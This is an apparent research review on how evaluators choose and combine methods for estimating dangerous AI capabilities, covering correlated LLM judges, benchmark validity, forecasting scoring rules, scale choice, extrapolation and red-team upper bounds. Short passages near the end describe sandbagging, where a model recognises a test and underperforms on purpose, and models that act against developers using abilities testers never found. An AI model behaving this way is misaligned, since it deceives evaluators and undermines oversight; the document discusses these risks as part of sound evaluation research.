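Evaluators often use language models to grade other models' answers, and some combine several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent those errors are. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people.

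The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The formula that earlier converted related AI models into a number of independent ones gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18,

with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. The nine judges therefore carried about as much information as two independent ones. More judges of the same kind would hardly help, because at this correlation no panel can be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6 independent judges.

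The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, which would be expected on fewer than one item if their errors were independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them.

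Some questions are harder for everyone, which makes judges' errors coincide. To test how much of the correlation this explains, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty, as measured by human disagreement. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way explains little of the original correlation. Better ways of combining the votes, including Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

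The sentence task is very different from estimating dangerous capabilities. Some of the "errors" may also be reasonable answers to ambiguous items, because a third of the sample came from the items on which people disagreed most. But two other sets of language problems gave similar figures, 2.35 and 2.48, and a task in which judges chose the better of two answers gave 2.0. These results are a reason for caution about simulated expert panels like the one Murray and colleagues used, in which a single model played five experts. At a correlation of 0.391, five judges are equivalent to about 1.95 independent ones, and five profiles played by one model may well be equivalent to fewer.

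### Benchmarks that share a name

Agreement between benchmarks is informative only if they measure the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped benchmarks with similar stated aims into four capability concepts, such as reasoning, and seven safety concepts, such as bias. They then measured how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models.

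Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. When two benchmarks disagree, one may be a poor measure, or both may be sound measures of different things. The correlation between them doesn't show which explanation is right. If they measure different things, the three-method formula would count that difference as error.

Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Their rankings were often as similar for different concepts as for the same concept, so agreement between two reasoning benchmarks may reflect general ability rather than reasoning in particular. The same could happen with danger estimates. If B and C both measure general ability and only A measures hacking, B and C share an error, which is the part of general ability unrelated to hacking, and A looks like the worst method.

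Format can have this effect too. In some cases, benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format agreed more closely than benchmarks with the same label. One version of BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues point out that it is often the only bias benchmark that developers report for new commercial models.

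The study left out tasks with more than one exchange, so it includes nothing like AISI's simulated attacks. It still suggests that, before using agreement to rank two hacking tests, evaluators should check that the tests agree more with each other than with tests of general ability, and that they don't agree merely because they share a format.

### Scoring experts against each other

Ordinary scoring rules can't grade an expert's estimate of a risk when the event may not happen for decades. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for how closely they predict the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and forecast well, the best way to predict its median is to work out the true answer.

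Their first study compared this with ordinary scoring on questions whose answers arrived within weeks. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online predicted ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One competed for prizes based on Brier scores, another competed for prizes based on closeness to the predictions of a panel of superforecasters, and the third was entered in a random prize draw.

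| Condition | People | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The errors are standardized, and lower is better. On central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring (*p* = 0.40) and clearly better than random prizes. On the full range, from each person's 5th percentile to their 95th, it did slightly worse than Brier scoring (*p* = 0.03). The second result matters too because estimates of dangerous capabilities depend heavily on such ranges.

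In the second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths under 11 possible policies and two combinations of policies. The teams worked for two weeks in the summer of 2020 without contact with each other, and each forecaster's bonus depended on how close their forecasts were to the other team's median. The teams' rankings of the policies by predicted lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83.

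The forecasters who agreed closely on the policy rankings also shared a large error, because their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For the whole of 2021 it was about 110,000, but just under 317,000 people had died by late September. Nobody can directly check the policy rankings, because the United States did not try each policy separately. Later research supports parts of them, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but offers little support for the forecasters' top single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

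### The pull towards consensus

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 schemes for rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them. The simplest pay people for giving the same answer, which rewards them for guessing the majority answer. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture does better to answer just "lynx", because few others will know the exact species.

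In the model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster cares about both accuracy and the prize. Her best report is an average of her own estimate and the forecast she expects from the others, weighted by how much she cares about each goal, so a larger prize moves her report further from her own estimate. An expert who puts the chance of an attack at 10% and expects the others to say 2% would report 6% if she cared equally about accuracy and the prize, and 4% if she cared three times as much about the prize.

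Karger and colleagues reply that she has no reason to expect a wrong answer from forecasters with excellent records. They also recommend large teams, so that useful information is unlikely to be known to only one person. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

This reply works for public information but not for confidential results on an unreleased AI model, which people outside the company have almost no chance of finding. An expert who knew of such results would expect the other team to miss them, and so would lose money by using them. In a survey after the second study, 7 of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, although by only about 15% on average.

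Lehmann also argues that the first study was an easy test, because its participants had to predict the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they probably trusted more than themselves, rather than those of a group like their own. He finds the evidence for such schemes in general too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. In one experiment he describes, people playing a simple repeated game soon coordinated on false answers that paid better, while people on a flat fee were more honest, though the game made coordination unusually easy. He also cites a more favourable study, in which scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved their accuracy on rare events about as much as Brier scoring did.

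The same effect would distort a ranking of estimation methods. In the first invented example, methods A, B and C rated one model at 4, 7 and 8. B's rating is the closest to the median of the other two, so ranking the methods by that closeness would put B first whatever the model's true level was.

### Correcting for a noisy reference

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, try to remove this pull. They score forecasts against an imperfect reference, such as another person's judgement, and correct for the reference's known error rates. Let *m* be the chance that the reference says no when the truth is yes, and *f* the chance that it says yes when the truth is no. If a forecast would score *S*₁ when the truth is yes and *S*₀ when it is no, its corrected score is

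((1 − *f*)*S*₁ − *mS*₀) / (1 − *m* − *f*) when the reference says yes,

((1 − *m*)*S*₀ − *fS*₁) / (1 − *m* − *f*) when it says no.

On average, the corrected score equals the score the forecast would have received against the truth. For example, suppose a test fails 20% of models that can do a task and passes 10% of those that can't. A forecast of 0.7 that a model can do the task has a Brier score of 0.09 if it can and 0.49 if it can't. The corrected scores are about −0.024 after a pass and 0.547 after a fail. For a model that can do the task, these average 0.8 × (−0.024) + 0.2 × 0.547, or about 0.09, which matches the score against the truth.

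The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose models can really do 60% of a set of tasks. Method A always forecasts 0.7 and method B always forecasts 0.4, so A is closer to the truth. The cheap test passes only 0.8 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 52%, which is closer to B's forecast. Uncorrected Brier scores would therefore rank B first, while corrected scores rank A first.

Evaluators rarely know a reference's error rates. Liu and Chen therefore estimate them from people's reports on many questions and one piece of information about how common each true answer is. In seven sets of human judgements, the resulting scores ranked reports much as scores based on the truth did. In a large forecasting competition, the scores were close to participants' real average Brier scores.

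Their estimates of the error rates assume that people's errors are independent given the true answer, so a shared error can undo the correction. If weak elicitation makes the cheap test miss 50% of real successes while evaluators still assume 20%, the test marks 34% of the tasks as successes. The corrected estimate of the true rate is then (0.34 − 0.1)/0.7, or about 34%, and B ranks first again.

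## What these tests cannot settle, and how to choose regardless

A method could rank first in every comparison described so far and still mislead its users. Collecting more results doesn't always help, because some facts about a dangerous capability don't affect test results. Models and tests also change after evaluators have ranked the methods. Companies still have to decide what to release, so they need a way to choose a method even when none is clearly best.

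### Data fix the order but not the distances

Suppose an item-response method gives three AI models scores of 1, 2 and 3. On tasks with a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1, they should pass 27%, 50% and 73% of the time. Now replace every score θ with *t* = *e*^θ and every difficulty *b* with *d* = *e*^*b*. The scores become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and the item curve becomes

*P*(pass) = *t*ᵃ / (*t*ᵃ + *d*ᵃ).

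The strongest model now has a score of 20.1 and faces tasks with a difficulty of 7.4, so it passes 20.1/27.5, or 73%, as before. Every other prediction is also unchanged, so no held-out test or likelihood ratio can favour one set of scores over the other. The two sets still describe progress differently. The two steps between models are equal on the original scale, but on the new one the second step is 2.7 times as large as the first.

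Wallmark, Josefsson and Wiberg (2024) explain in *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* that any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores produces an equally valid model, so the distances between scores have no inherent meaning. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), which deals with country rankings in school tests, shows that once statisticians require a logistic curve, they can only shift or stretch the scale. The distances therefore come from the choice of curve. Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve because it was simple and roughly matched how benchmark scores behave. Those are good reasons to use it for predictions, but weak ones for believing that equal gaps in the index are equal gaps in ability.

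The choice of scale can also reverse a ranking of methods. If a model's true level is 2, method A estimates 1 and method B estimates 2.9, then B is closer, with an error of 0.9 against A's 1. If all three values are exponentiated, the true level becomes 7.4, A's estimate becomes 2.7 and B's becomes 18.2. A is then closer, with an error of 4.7 against B's 10.8. Anyone who ranks methods by squared error therefore has to justify the scale as well.

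Some researchers think the distances between scores do mean something. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites the view that one student can meaningfully be said to have twice another's odds of answering a class of questions correctly. With a discrimination of 1, each extra point on the original scale multiplies the odds of passing by 2.7 on every task. But this interpretation concerns test answers, and a system with twice the odds of solving a puzzle is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Wallmark and colleagues propose bit scales, which have a true zero and use units of information, but these also describe test answers.

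Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by reporting results that don't depend on the scale. Epoch AI, for example, calls the values on its index abstract numbers and converts them into expected scores on particular benchmarks. Evaluators can also repeat an analysis on several scales. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, replaced Epoch's index with two alternatives, and the direction of the two results it checked stayed the same. Decisions based on a threshold don't change if the threshold is rescaled along with the scores. A model that scores 3 exceeds a threshold of 2.5, and it still does after the rescaling, when its score is 20.1 and the threshold is 12.2.

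### A better predictor of the wrong thing

Suppose the ability to attack a real company is *G* + *S*, where *G* is a general ability the proxy tasks measure and *S* is a special skill they don't, such as staying hidden from defenders. *G* and *S* are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. Method A measures only *G*, without error. Method B measures *G* + *S* with random noise of variance 0.5, so its readings have a variance of 2.5.

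Evaluators can scale B's readings to suit whatever quantity they want to predict. With the best scaling, the remaining error is the quantity's variance minus (its squared covariance with B)/2.5. This error is 1 − 1²/2.5 = 0.6 for the proxies and 2 − 2²/2.5 = 0.4 for the target.

| Method | Mean squared error on proxies | Mean squared error on the target |
|---|---|---|
| A: measures *G* exactly | 0 | 1.0 |
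| B: measures *G* + *S* with noise | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A does much better than B on the proxies but worse on the target. Adding proxy tasks would only make evaluators more confident in A. They could tell that B's readings include a component unrelated to *G*, with a variance of 1.5, but not that two thirds of that variance is skill and one third is noise.

If the variance of *S* were below about 0.37, the ranking would not reverse, and A would also do better on the target. To find out whether it is, evaluators need at least some results that depend on *S*, such as attacks on a network with active defenders.

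Without such results, evaluators have to argue from the content of the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* distinguishes two inferences from a benchmark result. Researchers can check with data whether the result carries over to other benchmarks, but inferring performance on the task itself also needs a conceptual argument. The paper's main example is ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a picture. When researchers recreated the data set, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Benchmarks can therefore be better guides to the order of models than to their level of capability, but the order is of limited use to someone applying a danger threshold.

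ImageNet also shows why the content of a test matters. It counts an answer as correct if the assigned label is among the model's five guesses, so a model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer gets full marks. Testing the model on more pictures would not reveal anything odd about this scoring rule.

### Past the strongest model tested

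Evaluators mostly learn which methods work from models below the danger threshold, but they need the methods most for models near or above it. Suppose method A has a typical error of 0.5 up to level 6, where its hardest tests end, and can't give a reading above 6. Method B has a typical error of 1 at every level. On models up to level 5, A is more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.25 against B's 1. For a model at level 8, A gives a reading of about 6, so its squared error is about 4, while B's still averages 1.

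Trends have the same weakness. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's growth slows after its inflection point on 6 June 2025. It typically missed by about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential curve (mean squared errors of 27 and 340). Ge and colleagues warn that the two fits minimized different kinds of error, so the comparison isn't strict.

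The S-shaped curve had a much smaller error on past data, but it appears to have failed within months. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of 138 minutes in the same data, so the ceiling can't be much above 276 minutes, or 4.6 hours. METR's new, larger task suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by as much would bring it only to about 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of roughly 12 hours on that suite, though estimates this high are imprecise.

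Ge and colleagues offered the curve to show how fragile such forecasts are, not as a forecast of their own. They say that data alone can't rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau. They also propose a model in which capability is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. Growth from several such technologies can look exponential as long as a new one takes off when the last one slows, but past horizons don't show whether another breakthrough is coming.

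Companies often plan to watch for precursors, which are milder abilities that should appear before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be so small that a model crosses it between two rounds of testing. Or both may appear together because of a common cause, such as a new elicitation technique. An estimation method with an excellent record on precursors would give no warning in either case.

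Evaluators can test a ranking of methods on old data by picking a capability level that models passed some time ago, ranking the methods using only the models below it, and checking whether the ranking holds for the models above it. Pairwise judging would have failed such a test on mathematics with the models of early 2025, the first in its study that reasoned at length. Passing several of these tests gives some reason to trust a method at the next level, but that level may bring a kind of change that none of the tests included.

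### Errors that change as tests age

A method that used to be unbiased starts to underestimate the strongest models once a benchmark is saturated, even if the method itself hasn't changed. Zhu cites a study of sixty benchmarks which found that nearly half were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be.

When test questions enter the training data, scores overestimate capability instead. Suppose two models have each memorized the answers to 30% of a benchmark. The weaker model, which could solve half the questions without memorized answers, scores 30% + 70% × 50% = 65%. The stronger one, which could solve 90%, scores 93%. The leak raises the weaker model's score by 15 points and the stronger one's by only 3, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 28. A correction for underestimates, learned before the leak, would raise both scores further above the models' true capability.

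A model that recognises a test may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score could then fall as its ability rises.

Evaluators should therefore date each result in a method's record and give less weight to those from before a known change in the test.

### Can a test show what a model is unable to do?

Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capability under the current approach, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out everything a model can do. They say a model could do more with better scaffolding, further training, or what it learns during the task. A model that partly knows each component of an attack might pick up the rest from material it reads along the way, so it might be able to carry out the attack even if it failed every component when tested separately.

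Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats an upper bound as the purpose of a capability evaluation and sets conditions for getting one. Evaluators test the model with a "bounding adversary", a team at least as dangerous as the people they worry about. For example, a red team (testers acting as attackers) of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone-wolf terrorists likely to misuse the model. If the red team can't cause serious harm with the model, the terrorists probably can't either.

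The bound holds only while the model and its surroundings stay fixed, so evaluators have to repeat the work as scaffolding and training methods improve. They also have to keep the software secure so that they can still respond if a new bound is too high. If the model's weights are public, no red team can represent everyone who might improve it over the following years. Redwood Research also allows for a safety margin to cover imprecise elicitation. For instance, if better methods had raised success rates by at most half between earlier rounds of testing, evaluators who measured a rate of 20% would plan for 30% until the next round.

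Barnett and Thiergart disagree with Redwood Research less than it seems, because the two groups are describing different quantities. Barnett and Thiergart mean the most a model can do under any set-up, and they are right that nobody can try every set-up. Redwood Research considers only the set-ups that particular people could manage during a particular period. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle assess misuse this way if evaluators outperformed the attackers, but they think current evaluations fall short, and they doubt that evaluators can match a state with large resources and secret expertise.

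Researchers disagree more about models that act against their developers' wishes. Barnett and Thiergart argue that such a model could use abilities its testers never found, so comparing the testers with human attackers doesn't help. Redwood Research says how well elicitation works is a messy empirical question, and suggests testing it on models that developers have trained to underperform. It concedes that these tests can only show whether elicitation recovers an ability that someone has already observed.

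For misuse of a model with well-protected weights, the conditional bound seems good enough to use if evaluators publish its conditions with it. Retests can only count against low estimates, so the bound would also help rank methods by counting against high ones. In the example where A, B and C rated a model at 4, 7 and 8, a credible upper bound of 5 would put A ahead of both others.

### Probabilities nobody can check

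Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction rest on personal judgement, because there are no similar past events to calculate a frequency from and no reliable theory like the one that partly supports estimates for asteroid impacts. These judgements vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the median superforecaster said 0.38%.

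Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on other questions can't show who is right about rare events. In their example, two forecasters, F and G, answer separate sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability, and G does the same except that it never goes below 1%. They calculate that evaluators would need about a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that F scores better.

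Those numbers fall sharply if F and G answer the same questions. Evaluators can then subtract the scores case by case, and the 99% of questions on which F and G agree add no noise. On a question with a true probability below 1%, F's average advantage in log score is about 0.0025, and the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The number of such questions needed is

*n* ≈ 1.645² × 0.05² / 0.0025² ≈ 1,080,

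or about 108,000 questions in total. The Brier score needs slightly fewer. A thousand rare events is still a lot, but evaluators could collect them in fields such as accidents or company break-ins.

Someone who estimates the risk of break-ins well may know nothing about the risk of extinction, and their record on break-ins can't show whether they do. This weakens the argument from track records but doesn't refute it.

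A reader replies in a comment under the essay that if nobody can justify a high probability, nobody can justify a confident claim that restrictions are unnecessary either. That seems right, and it means that a government that refuses to give a number still acts on an implicit one. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader adds that these policies should also help if the risk is high.

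The objection applies less to estimates of dangerous capabilities, because most of them imply test results that someone can check. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of benchmark results and economic effects for this reason. The objection applies mainly to estimating a yearly chance of catastrophe from a capability, and a company can often decide whether to release a model without that estimate, by comparing the capability with a threshold.

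### Fix the rules first and drop the failures

When no method is clearly best, evaluators can easily pick the one whose answer they like. To prevent this, they can register the protocol before they see the results. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) preregistered its forecasts by publishing the fitted equations when it first came out, so that anyone could test them on later models.

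A registration needs to specify the protocol for held-out tests, the scale on which errors are measured, and the loss function. Rescaling the errors can change which method wins, and so can changing how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. The registration should also state what the evaluators will do in response to each possible result. Zhu's plan left out the choice of learner, and that omission alone left the winner undetermined.

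The next step is to drop methods that fail easy tests. This rules out expert best-of-N, which predicted a 0.4% chance of success on a task that the model completed 96% of the time. It also rules out any method that predicts hacking results worse than a plain average of earlier models, or that assigns less risk to a model that is better at everything.

Any test used to drop methods must have a low chance of failing a sound one by bad luck. If that chance is 5% on each of ten independent tests, a sound method has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Reducing it to 1% per test lowers the overall chance to about 10%.

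### Average the methods or take the highest

Several methods will usually survive. One way to combine them is stacking, a weighted average with weights chosen to give the lowest error on held-out results. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For two unbiased methods whose errors have variances *v*₁ and *v*₂ and covariance *k*, the best weight on the first method is

*w*₁ = (*v*₂ − *k*) / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ − 2*k*), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

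If the two methods have error variances of 1 and 4 and their errors are uncorrelated, the first method gets a weight of 0.8 and the second gets 0.2. The combined error variance is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than the better method's variance of 1. If the errors have a covariance of 1, the first method gets all the weight, because giving any to the second would increase the combined variance.

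Weighting two methods by their prequential likelihood usually puts almost all the weight on one of them as results accumulate. Stacking keeps both for as long as their errors partly cancel.

Because stacking learns its weights from proxy results, the proxy-target reversal affects it too. In the example with *G* and *S*, stacking would give all the weight to method A and have an error of 1.0 on the target. A plain average of the two raw readings would have an error of 0.375, slightly lower than B's best error. This is a good reason to use equal weights when evaluators suspect that the proxies miss something important, or when they have too few results to estimate the weights.

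Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that averaging improves forecasts of AI risk, since most forecasters may share the same biases, and averaging can't remove a shared error. The average also depends on the scale. The average of 1 and 3 is 2, but the exponential rescaling turns them into 2.7 and 20.1, whose average of 11.4 corresponds to about 2.4 on the original scale. The median of three or more methods is more stable, and with an odd number of methods it doesn't depend on the scale.

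Taking the highest credible estimate doesn't depend on the choice of scale. It suits the evidence from passed tests, because each pass sets a lower bound on capability and only the highest bound matters. It also protects against weak elicitation that affects some methods more than others. Where a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm, a company may accept a few overestimates for this protection.

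The main drawback of using the highest credible estimate is that it rises with the number of methods. If the methods are unbiased and have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54. A single careless method can also determine the result. If the rule restricts nearly every model, companies will look for reasons to say that the methods that give high estimates are not credible. The registered protocol should therefore state the conditions a method must meet to count as credible.

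A sensible compromise is to take the highest level that a model has genuinely demonstrated as a floor. Averaging it with lower estimates would discard something evaluators know. Above that floor, they can combine the surviving methods into a range and choose a point near the top. If the loss is proportional to the error, and an underestimate is ten times as bad as an overestimate of the same size, the best choice is the 91st percentile (10/11). This gives a cautious estimate that doesn't keep rising as evaluators add more methods.

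### Buy the measurement that could change the decision

Evaluators can also pay for more evidence, and its value depends on how it would change their decision. Suppose restricting a model loses 10 units of value and releasing a dangerous one loses 100. If one surviving method implies a 5% chance that the model is dangerous and another implies 20%, the expected loss from release is 5 units under the first method and 20 under the second, so release is the better choice under the first and restriction under the second.

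Two further tests are available. The broad test misses 20% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. The strict test misses half of the dangerous models but never raises a false alarm. The value of a test is how much it lowers the expected loss of the best decision.

| Test | Value if the chance of danger is 5% | Value if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Broad test | 2.65 | 3.6 |
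| Strict test | 2.25 | 0 |

At 20%, the strict test is worth nothing, even though it gives the wrong answer for only 10% of models, compared with 12% for the broad test. After a pass on the strict test, the chance of danger is still 11%, so the company would restrict the model anyway. A clean result on the broad test lowers the chance to about 5%, which is low enough to justify release. The broad test is worth buying at any price below 2.65 whichever method is right, so evaluators don't have to rank the two methods before ordering it.

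The same reasoning helps to choose between real measurements. A retest with a larger token budget is cheap, but it can only raise the lower bound on capability. It is most useful when a company plans to release a model, because a higher bound could stop the release. If the company already plans to restrict the model, a higher bound would not change that decision, so the company should instead pay for evidence that could lower the estimate, such as a strong red team working under Redwood Research's conditions or an uplift trial large enough to rule out the smallest effect that would matter.
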